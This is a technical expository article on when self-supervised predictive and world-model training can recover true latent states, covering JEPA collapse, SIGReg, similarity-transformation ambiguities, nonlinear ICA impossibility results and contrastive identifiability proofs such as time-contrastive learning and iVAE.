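# Identifiability of Latent States in Self-Supervised Predictive and World-Model Learning

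## Latent states, predictive training and what it means to identify a state

Identifiability is a property of statistical models and, by extension, of training methods. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the model's assumptions and complete knowledge of the observable data narrow it to a single value, or to a family of values that differ in some known way. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the problem back to factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few unseen factors. If the factors are Gaussian, rotated versions of them fit the data equally well.

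The same problem arises in self-supervised learning, which trains neural networks on unlabelled data, often by making them predict one part of the data from another. Some of these networks are world models, which predict how a scene will change, usually in response to an action, so that a planner can try out actions before a robot takes them. A world model carries an internal state from one prediction to the next. Accurate prediction might require this state to match the real state of the scene, or many different internal codes might predict equally well.

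### A robot arm and its camera

Reacher, a control task from the DeepMind Control Suite, simulates an arm with two joints. The shoulder and wrist angles determine the arm's pose. These angles are the latent state z = (θ₀, θ₁). They generate what the camera shows, but the network never receives them. The observation map g is a renderer that turns the angles into a 64 × 64 colour picture, x = g(z). This map is far from linear, since averaging two pictures of the arm pixel by pixel produces a double exposure rather than an arm halfway between the two poses.

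An encoder f, a neural network, turns the picture into a short list of numbers, the representation f(x). *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this arm as a test case and gives the encoder two outputs to match the two angles. We then study the composed map h(z) = f(g(z)), which takes the true angles to the learned numbers. If h(z) = z, the encoder has recovered the angles exactly. A researcher can plot h in a simulator, where the angles are known, but not with real video, which is why people want proofs about what h has to be.

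World models add a predictor, a second network that maps the current representation to the next one. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains such a system on Reacher and three other environments. Its predictor takes the current representation and an action and predicts the representation of the next frame. To plan, the system feeds the predictor's outputs back into it for several steps (a rollout) and searches for actions that bring the last predicted representation close to that of a goal picture.

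When two latent states produce the same observation, no encoder can tell them apart, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that exact recovery is then impossible in general. In Reacher, for example, the shoulder can turn without limit, so angles that differ by a full turn give identical images. A single frame also does not show how fast the joints are moving. Most theorems therefore assume that g loses no information about z.

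### Three kinds of training objective

Reconstruction is the oldest approach. A decoder network is trained to rebuild the picture x from f(x) with as little pixel error as possible. The representation has to keep whatever the decoder needs, including many details nobody cares about. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, describes two image patches that show the same object but differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting, texture or compression. A reconstruction loss counts all of those differences as errors.

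Contrastive learning drops the decoder and trains on pairs of observations. It pulls together the representations of related observations (positive pairs), such as neighbouring frames of a video or two crops of one photograph, and pushes apart those of unrelated observations (negative pairs). Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the attracting force alignment and the repelling force uniformity.

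A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses positive pairs (x, x′) without needing negatives. The encoder processes both observations, a predictor P maps the first representation to a guess at the second, and training reduces the expected squared error

E‖P(f(x)) − f(x′)‖².

The error is measured between representations, so the encoder can leave out detail that would not help the prediction. Some versions omit the predictor. LeJEPA, the version with the most developed identifiability theory, aligns the two representations directly. In terms of the latent state, its loss is E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖².

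### Collapse, and the guards against it

Both formulas have a trivial solution in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every picture and the predictor copies its input. The loss is then exactly zero, but the representation is useless. This is called complete collapse. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *JEPA for RL* (2025), it showed up as a variance below 10⁻⁷ in the representations across a batch of inputs. In a second kind, dimensional collapse, the representations fill only a low-dimensional slice of the space. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) points out that reconstruction resists both kinds of collapse because the decoder cannot rebuild different pictures from one vector. A JEPA has no decoder, so it needs another way to prevent collapse.

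The most common guard is a stop-gradient. During each update, the optimizer treats the target f(x′) as a constant, so it only moves the prediction towards the target. Many systems also compute the target with a slowly updated average of past encoders. This works well in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that such updates do not in general minimize any well-defined objective, which makes it harder to apply a theory about optimal solutions. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), the averaged targets also give no explicit control over how the representations are distributed.

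A more explicit guard is to penalize collapse in the loss. *VICReg* (2021) combines three terms: one pulls positive pairs together, one keeps the spread of every coordinate above a threshold, and one removes correlations between coordinates. The last two push the representation towards whitening, which means identity covariance (and, in the usual definition, zero mean). But *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) swept the weight on the spread term over five orders of magnitude and found that training still collapsed when the weight was too low.

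Whitening also leaves the shape of the distribution open. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of points spread along two crossing lines, like the letter X. Each coordinate is a standard Gaussian and the covariance is the identity, yet the points plainly do not form a round Gaussian cloud. Their regularizer, SIGReg, is meant to catch such cases. It projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures, in each direction, how far the projected values are from a standard Gaussian:

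SIGReg = average over directions a of T(a·f(x₁), …, a·f(x_n)).

LeJEPA is the alignment loss plus SIGReg. Here T is the Epps–Pulley statistic, which compares the Fourier transform of the sample with that of the Gaussian. The method is sound in principle because a distribution whose projections are standard Gaussian in every direction must itself be an isotropic Gaussian, with the same spread in all directions. For the X, projecting onto one arm is enough to show that the distribution isn't Gaussian, since the points on the other arm all land at zero.

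In practice the test is weaker than that argument suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, optimized batches of 256 representations in 64 dimensions while confining them to a smaller subspace. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed SIGReg's test, and so did 90% of those confined to 32. Testing more directions did not help, though a batch of 1,024 exposed the 48-dimensional cases. They also found that the features of trained LeJEPA encoders are not isotropic, partly because the alignment term favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images. Theorems about LeJEPA usually assume that the Gaussian constraint holds exactly, which is an idealization for image encoders of this kind.

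Even a perfect guard would not determine what the representation means, because an encoder can keep all the information about the arm and still mix the two angles together.

### Identifiability as a claim about every optimum

In the textbook definition, a model is identifiable if two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, we can estimate it from enough tosses. Suppose instead that a computer draws a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads when the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no estimator can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2, however much data it has.

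For learned representations, the definition of identifiability requires a world and a learner. The world consists of a distribution of latent pairs (z, z′) and a class of possible observation maps g. The learner consists of a loss and its constraints. The latent state is identifiable up to a class of maps if every composed map h that reaches the best possible loss in that world belongs to the class. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) gives the general form of this definition, which works for any class of invertible maps.

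Identifiability requires every optimal encoder to fall within the class, so one optimal encoder outside it refutes the claim, even if another recovers the joint angles. Klindt and colleagues note that identifiability depends on both the world and the learner, and Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, likewise treats it as a property of the whole modelling framework, not of the latent state alone. The question "are JEPAs identifiable?" therefore has no answer until the loss and the world are specified. Many recodings of the state do equally well under a bare prediction loss, but Klindt and colleagues prove that only rotations and reflections remain under LeJEPA's loss in a suitable Gaussian world.

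### What each class of maps allows a reader to conclude

*ICE-BeeM* (2020) argues that recovery up to an equivalence class is useful only if the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions. The table applies the usual classes to the arm, with both angles standardized to mean zero and variance one.

| Class | Form of h | A reader may conclude | A reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
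| Any invertible map | h(z) = a(z), with a one-to-one | Different poses have different representations, so the information is all there | Anything from single coordinates, distances or straight lines |
| Component-wise maps | hᵢ(z) = aᵢ(z_π(i)), with π a reordering and each aᵢ invertible | Each learned number depends on one joint only | Which joint it is, or that equal steps in the number are equal turns of the joint |
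| Linear maps | h(z) = Az, with A invertible | Linear regression recovers both angles; straight paths stay straight | That one number means one joint, or that distances are right |
| Rotations and reflections | h(z) = Qz, with QᵀQ = I | As for linear maps, and distances between poses are right | That one number means one joint |
| Reordering with sign | hᵢ(z) = ±z_π(i) | Each number is one joint angle, at the right scale | Which joint it is, or which direction of turn is positive |

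The rows are only partly ordered by strength. Rotations are a special case of linear maps, but linear maps and component-wise maps only partly overlap. Recovery up to reordering and sign changes satisfies every other row's requirement. There are also intermediate cases. For example, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines recovery by blocks, which separates groups of variables from each other but may leave the variables within each group mixed.

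A rotation by 45 degrees turns the first learned number into (θ₀ − θ₁)/√2 and the second into (θ₀ + θ₁)/√2. This doesn't harm a planner that measures the distance to a goal pose, because the rotation preserves distances. But it is useless for moving one joint by changing one learned number, because changing either number moves both joints. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that must slide a cup to the left and leave a nearby knife where it is. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can shift the knife.

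A weaker form of identifiability is sometimes enough. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) studies how whole vectors of hidden variables cause one another, for which it suffices to recover each vector up to an invertible map. Separating the components within each vector generally takes extra assumptions.

### Linear probes and R²

To test a trained encoder, researchers freeze it and fit a linear regression (or a linear classifier, for categories) from its representations to some quantity they know, such as a joint angle. This is a linear probe. The usual score for a regression is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe accounts for:

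R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where ẑ is the probe's prediction and z̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0. On data held out from the fit the score can be negative. For the arm, Klindt and colleagues fitted the regression on 10,000 images and scored it on another 10,000.

The direction of the regression matters. Regressing the angles on the representation shows whether the angles can be read out from it, while regressing the representation on the angles shows whether the representation is a linear function of them. An encoder that outputs the shoulder angle twice gets a perfect score on the second test, but the first test recovers only the shoulder angle and nothing about the wrist angle.

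R² also does not distinguish between some rows of the table. Applying an invertible matrix to the representation does not change how well a linear probe can recover the angles, so a score of 1 is consistent with a general linear map, a rotation or a signed reordering. To check for a rotation, Klindt and colleagues measure how far the fitted matrix is from orthogonal. R² can also understate how well the angles are identified, since a linear probe would score below 1 on a representation that holds each joint angle separately but on a nonlinear scale.

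### Three things that are not identifiability

Identifiability theorems mostly describe infinite data, and an encoder trained on finite batches can miss an identifiable state. In one simulation with 4,096 latent variables, Klindt and colleagues got an R² of 0.66 from LeJEPA with batches of 256, and 0.9994 when they raised the batch size to 1,024 without changing the world or the objective. They attribute the failure to batches smaller than the dimension, whose covariance cannot have full rank. This may not fully explain the failure, since recovery had held up at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions with the same batches of 256.

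The theorems also describe the global optimum, which training may never reach. When the same team removed batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations) from the arm's encoder, about 36% of runs collapsed to constant outputs. These collapses are evidence about the optimizer and the architecture, but they don't contradict a theorem about optimal solutions. Getting close to the optimum is not always enough either. Reizinger and colleagues point to cases where the loss is nearly saturated and models with slightly different losses are qualitatively different.

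Good accuracy on a later task is the easiest of the three to mistake for identifiability, but it tests only the variables that the task uses. If a classifier can name the object in a photograph without using the object's orientation, its accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder kept the orientation. Reizinger and colleagues add that methods which capture more of the latent variables sometimes classify slightly worse, so choosing an encoder by its accuracy can favor one that discards more of the state.

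## Proofs that prediction alone leaves the state undetermined

Finding a second state that predicts equally well is enough to show that prediction does not determine the state. The argument is easiest in a linear system, where it takes one line of algebra, and almost the same line works for a JEPA.

### Two descriptions of one linear system

A linear state-space model has a state that changes by a fixed matrix A at every step, and a sensor that reads a fixed linear combination of the state:

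zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ,  xₜ = Czₜ.

The sensor reading k steps after a state z is therefore CAᵏz. Now choose any invertible matrix T and describe the same system by the state Tz, the transition matrix TAT⁻¹ and the sensor matrix CT⁻¹. The predicted reading is

CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTz = CAᵏz,

because each T⁻¹ cancels the T next to it. Engineers call the step from A to TAT⁻¹ a similarity transformation. Noise and actions don't get in its way. A disturbance w in the old state becomes Tw in the new one, and an action that used to add b to the state now adds Tb.

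Suppose two quantities decay separately, one keeping 90% of its value at each step and the other 50%, and a sensor reads their sum. Then A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and C = (1, 1). Let T have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it replaces the first quantity with the sum and keeps the second. Then TAT⁻¹ has rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5), and CT⁻¹ = (1, 0). Starting from z = (1, 2), the two models run as follows.

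| Step | Separate state (z₁, z₂) | Coupled state (z₁ + z₂, z₂) | Sensor reading in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1) | (1.9, 1) | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.5) | (1.31, 0.5) | 1.31 |

In the separate description, neither variable affects the other, while in the coupled one, z₂ lowers the other variable, the sum z₁ + z₂, through the entry −0.4. An engineer would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether one part of the system influences another, depending on which model they used, even though both make identical predictions. Setting the second variable to zero while holding the first fixed also has a different effect in each description. In the separate description, this removes z₂ and the sensor drops from 3 to 1. In the coupled description, the first variable is the sum, which has to stay at 3, so z₁ must rise to make up the difference.

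Both models have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, since a similarity transformation never changes eigenvalues. The decay rates can therefore be identified from the readings, as long as the sensor picks up both quantities. Diagonalizing the coupled matrix recovers the real variables here, up to order and scale, but only because we built the example from separate quantities. If the real variables were the coupled ones, the same procedure would return the wrong answer. And if both quantities decayed at 0.9, TAT⁻¹ would equal A for every T, so the transition matrix would give no basis for choosing one description over another.

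Quellec lists linearity and Gaussianity among the strong assumptions that the identifiability of state-space models often depends on. In this example, linearity narrows the alternatives to invertible matrices, but T can be any invertible matrix unless a further requirement fixes it.

### The same freedom in a JEPA

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, prove the corresponding result for a JEPA that predicts perfectly. Suppose P(f(x)) = f(x′) for every positive pair. Replace the encoder by Tf(x) and the predictor by the function that takes r to TP(T⁻¹r). The new prediction is

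TP(T⁻¹Tf(x)) = TP(f(x)) = Tf(x′),

which is exactly the new target, so the loss is still zero. When P is a matrix A, the new predictor is TAT⁻¹ and we are back at the linear system.

Zhang and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why a linear map can often align JEPAs that were trained separately. The explanation is incomplete because the lemma proves only that linearly related encoders can have the same loss. As they acknowledge, it does not prove that all encoders with the same loss are linearly related.

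In fact, nothing in the calculation needs T to be linear. For any invertible map a, the encoder a(f(x)) and the predictor a(P(a⁻¹(r))) also reach zero loss, provided the predictor network can represent the new function. Take the two decaying quantities again and recode them as u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₂ + z₁². The recoded state evolves by

u₁′ = 0.9u₁,  u₂′ = 0.5u₂ + 0.31u₁².

A linear predictor excludes this code because it cannot produce the squared term, but a small neural network can. Training a JEPA with a flexible predictor therefore does not favor z over u.

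Restricting the predictor to linear functions reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If a single variable follows z′ = 0.9z, its cube follows u′ = 0.729u, which is also linear. The decay rate is different, so a nonlinear recoding can change the eigenvalues, which every linear recoding preserves.

### What changes when the error is not zero

Most futures are only partly predictable, so the predictor makes some error e. Recoding by T turns e into Te, which changes the squared loss from E‖e‖² to E‖Te‖². Zhang and colleagues show that the new loss lies between σ_min² and σ_max² times the old one, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest factors by which T stretches a vector. For the T in the example, σ_min² and σ_max² are about 0.38 and 2.62. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, so it leaves the loss unchanged.

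The squared loss therefore favors smaller-scale codes over others that carry the same information. Halving every coordinate cuts the loss to a quarter without improving any prediction about the world, and repeated halving leads, in the limit, to complete collapse. Shrinking only the least predictable directions also lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that weight decay and standardized features discourage extreme rescaling in practice, but these are additions to the prediction objective.

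Whitening prevents shrinking because, if z has identity covariance, Tz has covariance TTᵀ, which equals the identity only if T is a rotation or reflection. For nonlinear codes, the covariance constrains less and the noise starts to matter. Let z be a standard Gaussian variable and let z′ = 0.9z + noise, where the noise is independent of z and Gaussian with variance 0.19. The best predictor of z′ from z has an expected squared error of 0.19. The code u = z³/√15 also has mean zero and variance one, and it loses no information because z can be recovered from u. However, even the best nonlinear predictor of u′ from u has an expected squared error of about 0.30.

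If the scale is fixed and the world has some noise, a loss on representations can separate codes that would both reach zero error without noise. A loss on observations could not, because a decoder with enough capacity could take the cube root of the cubed code and predict the next picture equally well from either one.

The loss favors predictable coordinates, which need not be the true ones. If the true variable were u, the loss would still be lower for z. Klindt and colleagues raise the related concern that an expressive predictor might compensate for a nonlinear distortion of the state and leave the loss unchanged, but they did not see this in simulation. With eight Gaussian latent variables and noisy pairs, R² was 0.988 with a neural-network predictor and 0.989 without a predictor. The cube suggests that this is because the predictor can adapt to a distortion but can't remove the unpredictability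 that the distortion adds.

### Requiring independent coordinates

In many worlds the true variables vary independently of one another, so a designer might require the learned variables to do the same. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to look for statistically independent variables behind mixed signals, such as single voices in a recording of a crowded room. When the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA recovers the sources up to order and scale (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021, *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*).

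Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and that these differ in more than the trivial ways familiar from the linear case. The usual reference for the result is their 1999 journal article, which also contains a positive result for a strongly restricted class of nonlinearities. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen summarizes the article as a proof that the solution is "highly non-unique" if the data has no temporal structure.

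The construction goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. Take any two variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other. Keep x₁, and replace x₂ by its conditional percentile:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, then y₂ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y₂ is independent of height. With more variables, we replace each one with its percentile given all the earlier ones.

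The robot arm shows why this fails. Suppose the joint angles θ₀ and θ₁, suitably scaled, are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Let the first learned variable be s = θ₀ + θ₁, the direction of the outer link, and let the second be the percentile of the wrist angle θ₁ among all poses with the same s. At s = 0, θ₁ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so θ₁ = 0.5 is at the 75th percentile. At s = 1, θ₁ must lie between 0 and 1, so θ₁ = 0.5 is only at the 50th percentile.

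The two learned variables are independent and together determine the pose. Rescaling each one separately gives it the same uniform distribution as the true angles. An ICA method that checks for independence, the right distributions and complete information would therefore accept them, even though each variable depends on both joints.

We could have started from almost any other function of the pose instead of s. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component. Assuming non-Gaussian components makes the linear case identifiable but doesn't help here, because the rescaling can produce any distributions we choose. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent variables even when the true sources are dependent, so finding independent coordinates is not evidence that the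 true sources are independent.

Some plausible extra principles also fail to make the latent variables identifiable. Gresele and colleagues examine a criterion from causal inference that requires the distribution of the sources to be uncorrelated with how much the mixing function stretches volume at each point. Darmois's variables always satisfy this criterion because they are uniform, and nothing can correlate with a constant density. Gresele and colleagues instead propose restricting the observation map so that small changes in different latent variables move the observation in perpendicular directions. They show that this excludes a large class of counterexamples, but they do not prove identifiability.

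### The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if changing one true factor changes one learned coordinate. Many methods of the 2010s tried to learn such representations from unlabelled pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary worlds. Their proof starts from the true factors and builds a mixed-up copy with exactly the same distribution. For independent factors with a known density, the recipe is:

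1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Turn each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian vector, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, coordinate by coordinate.

Step 3 mixes the factors but preserves their distribution, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation. Suppose that two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rotation is by 45 degrees. The point (0.5, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.84) in step 2, (−0.60, 0.60) in step 3 and (0.28, 0.72) at the end. If we raise only the first factor to 0.6, the result is (0.34, 0.78), so both coordinates have changed. Locatello and colleagues prove that every new coordinate depends on every original factor almost everywhere, and that infinitely many rotations have this effect.

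Let f(z) be the copy of z. Suppose one world generates pictures by drawing z and rendering it with g, while another draws f(z), applies the inverse of f, and then renders the result with g. Both worlds produce the same distribution of pictures, so the pictures can't show which world an encoder is in. Yet an encoder that disentangles the factors of one world must entangle those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

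Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois, which is fair as far as non-uniqueness is concerned, but Locatello and colleagues add an explicit alternative in which every new factor depends on every old one. They also note that real worlds may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. The theorem therefore does not rule out success, but it shows that assumptions about both the model and the data are unavoidable.

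Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time lacked the right assumptions. They trained six methods at six regularization strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a reconstruction model that also pushes its codes towards a simple distribution. The random seed and regularization strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. Such results would be expected if the objectives did not determine the factors, although poor optimization could also contribute.

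### A map that keeps a Gaussian Gaussian

Rotations preserve LeJEPA's Gaussian target and do little harm to a planner, but some other maps preserve it just as exactly and do far more damage. Klindt and colleagues use one of these as an observation map in two dimensions:

g(z) = R(π‖z‖)z,

where ‖z‖ is the distance of z from the origin and R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ. Each point turns about the origin by π times its own distance. The points (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0) go to (0, 0.5), (−1, 0), (0, −1.5) and (2, 0), so a straight line through the origin becomes a spiral.

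In a standard Gaussian, points are spread evenly around each circle centered on the origin. The map rotates each circle by some angle, so the points stay evenly spread and each circle keeps its share of them. The output is therefore exactly a standard Gaussian.

An encoder that copied this observation would satisfy the Gaussian constraint perfectly, so even an ideal version of SIGReg with unlimited data would not penalize it. The copy would keep all the information about z, but linear regression from it to z would reach an R² of only about 0.01.

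Adding perfect prediction does not always help. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. In suitable units, its position and velocity move around a circle at constant speed, so z′ = Qz for a fixed rotation Q. Suppose that the starting states of many such runs are Gaussian. Rotations in the plane can be applied in either order, and Q doesn't change ‖z‖, so the spiral code satisfies

g(Qz) = R(π‖z‖)Qz = QR(π‖z‖)z = Qg(z).

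The linear predictor Q therefore predicts the spiral code exactly, as it does the true state. The alignment loss without a predictor is also the same for both codes, because they have the same Gaussian distribution. The spiral code thus has zero prediction error, a linear predictor and an exactly Gaussian distribution, but it still mixes position with velocity by an amount that depends on the spring's energy.

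The tie holds only while the weight stays on its circle. Friction or random pushes would move it between circles, and the spiral turns each circle by a different angle. The states (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) are 0.1 apart, but their spiral codes are 0.34 apart, so the squared distance is about twelve times as large. In the simulations of Klindt and colleagues, random noise moves the state between circles from one observation of a pair to the other. With this noise, LeJEPA undid the spiral and recovered the latent variables with an R² of 0.989.

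## Proofs that use time, side information or contrast to recover latent variables

A round Gaussian cloud looks the same before and after the spiral. But if the data come in several batches, and the second latent variable varies more than the first in one of them, the cloud in that batch is elongated and the spiral visibly bends it. The first general proofs that nonlinear ICA can succeed use comparisons of this kind. They usually require only that the observation map be smooth and invertible. They avoid the impossibility result of Hyvärinen and Pajunen by assuming that the data are more than independent samples from one fixed distribution.

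### Time-contrastive learning

In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a long recording into segments and train a network to guess which segment each data point came from. After training, they discard the final classification layer and use the output of the layer below it as the representation f(x).

The latent variables must be independent, and their distributions must change from segment to segment. In the simplest version, variable zᵢ has the following log density in segment s:

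log p_s(zᵢ) = λᵢ(s) q(zᵢ) − log Z.

The function q is the same in every segment, λᵢ(s) changes with the segment, and Z makes the density integrate to one. With q(z) = −z²/2, each variable is Gaussian and λᵢ(s) is one over its variance. An example is a brain signal whose variance is low in some minutes and high in others.

The final layer is linear. With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the best classifier therefore satisfies

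w_s·f(x) + b_s = log p_s(x) − log p₁(x).

The density of an observation equals the density of its latent state times a factor for how much the observation map stretches or squeezes volume at that point. This factor can be extremely complicated, but it is the same in every segment, so it cancels in the difference:

w_s·f(x) + b_s = Σᵢ (λᵢ(s) − λᵢ(1)) q(zᵢ) + constant.

Each segment after the first gives one linear equation in the n unknowns q(z₁), …, q(zₙ). If the matrix of differences λᵢ(s) − λᵢ(1) has rank n, we can solve for them to get q(z) = Af(x) + d for some invertible matrix A.

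That leaves the matrix A and the function q. Linear ICA removes A up to order and scale, because the q(zᵢ) are independent and, since q has an upper bound, cannot be Gaussian. The function q is harder to undo because squaring loses the sign of zᵢ. In principle the sign is recoverable, because the observations with zᵢ = 0 form a surface that splits the data space into a positive and a negative half. With this step, the theory recovers each variable up to a monotonic function, though Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that the step may be very difficult to implement.

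In a simulation with 20 latent variables, the method recovered q(zᵢ) reasonably well through a nonlinear mixing network, while a linear method, a kernel method and an autoencoder all failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with deeper mixing networks.

### Why too few conditions fail

The rank condition requires more than a large number of segments. Take two Gaussian latent variables with mean zero and three possible segments.

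| Segment | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Log density minus that in segment A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | ⅜(z₁² + z₂²) + constant |
| C | 1 | 4 | ⅜z₂² + constant |

With A and B alone, the best classifier depends only on the distance from the origin, which the spiral doesn't change. In both segments the spiral code also has independent coordinates with the right variances, so even a method that compared the full distributions would accept it. Adding more segments in which the two variances rise and fall together would not help.

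The spiral moves the point (1.5, 0) to (0, −1.5), but with segment C the two points are no longer interchangeable. The density in C is half that in A at the first point and 1.16 times that in A at the second. The classifier now has to represent z₂² as well as z₁² + z₂², and subtracting z₂² from the sum gives z₁².

Two segments are too few even when the variances change by different amounts. If they go from (1, 1) to (4, 2), the classifier's output depends only on 3z₁² + 2z₂². We can then move points along the ellipses where this sum is constant, at speeds that leave both distributions unchanged. This gives another code that mixes the two latent variables and still fits perfectly. For n latent variables, the rank condition requires at least n + 1 segments.

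### Permutation-contrastive learning

Many signals have no such changes in distribution but still depend on their own past. Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, train a network to distinguish real stretches of a recording from stretches with shuffled time points. In the simplest version, each real example is a pair of neighbouring observations (x, x′), and each fake example pairs x with an observation from a random time.

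The output of the best classifier is the log density of the pair minus the log densities of its two members. The volume factors cancel again, and because the latent variables are independent, what remains is a sum with one term per variable:

Σᵢ [log p(zᵢ, zᵢ′) − log p(zᵢ) − log p(zᵢ′)].

The network's output must have the same form, a sum in which each term uses one learned coordinate at the two times. A code that mixes sources usually produces cross terms, such as z₁z₂′, that such a sum cannot express. Training with this constraint provably recovers the sources if their temporal dependence is strong enough and differs in a certain way from that of a Gaussian process. Unlike an earlier method based on autocorrelations, this one allows all the sources to have the same statistics.

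To see why Gaussian processes are an exception, suppose each variable has variance one and follows zᵢ′ = ρzᵢ + Gaussian noise. Its term in the sum is then

[2ρzᵢzᵢ′ − ρ²(zᵢ² + zᵢ′²)] / (2(1 − ρ²)) + constant.

If all the variables share the same ρ, the sum depends only on the dot product z·z′ and the lengths of z and z′. Rotations preserve all three, so a rotated code creates no cross terms and fits just as well. For Gaussian sources, permutation-contrastive learning therefore undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing but can leave a linear part. When the variables have different values of ρ, a rotation that mixes them creates cross terms, so the variables can be separated.

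### Side information of any kind

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) puts both methods into one framework. Each observation x comes with an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the time, the previous observation, a class label or the sound that accompanies a picture. The latent variables must be independent of one another given u. This condition can fail if u is computed from x, for instance, because conditioning on u can then make the latent variables dependent. Training again uses a classifier, which distinguishes real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u.

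The central condition, which they call the Assumption of Variability, requires u to have a strong and diverse effect on the latent distributions. Its exact form comes out of the proof. Write the true variables as functions zᵢ = vᵢ(y) of the learned coordinates y, and let qᵢ(zᵢ, u) be the log density of zᵢ given u. The classifier's output is a sum of terms that each involve one learned coordinate, so its derivative with respect to two different coordinates yⱼ and yₖ is zero. This gives

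Σᵢ [qᵢ″ ∂ⱼvᵢ ∂ₖvᵢ + qᵢ′ ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ] = c(y),

where primes are derivatives with respect to zᵢ. Only qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ depend on u. We can subtract the equation for one reference value of u from the equations for 2n other values, which removes c(y). If the 2n resulting vectors of changes in (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″) are linearly independent, every coefficient has to vanish. In particular ∂ⱼvᵢ ∂ₖvᵢ = 0, so no true variable depends on two learned ones. With 2n + 1 suitable values of u, then, the method recovers each latent variable up to order and an invertible one-variable function. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is invertible, although the simulations worked without enforcing this.

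The simple model of time-contrastive learning cannot meet this condition. Its qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ are both proportional to λᵢ(u), so they vary together and provide n independent directions of change instead of the required 2n. For such distributions, the theorem gives a weaker result, which identifies the q(zᵢ) only up to a linear mixture.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to variational autoencoders. Its model, iVAE, replaces the usual fixed distribution over latent variables with one that depends on u. If u changes the log density of each latent variable through k functions, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u such that the parameter changes from one value to the other nk are linearly independent. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are z and z².

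A single number, u, can be enough side information. In one of their examples, two Gaussian variables have variances u and u². The values u = 1, 2, 3 give the variance pairs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which satisfy the condition. If the variances were u and 2u, no set of values would satisfy it, because rescaling the second variable turns this into the case where the two variances are equal for every u.

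Under mild smoothness conditions, iVAE identifies the latent variables up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each when k is at least 2, or when k is 1 and the function is not monotonic (z², for example). It cannot do so for Gaussians in which only the means change, because rotating the latent variables and their means together gives exactly the same data. A linear ambiguity therefore remains however many values u takes.

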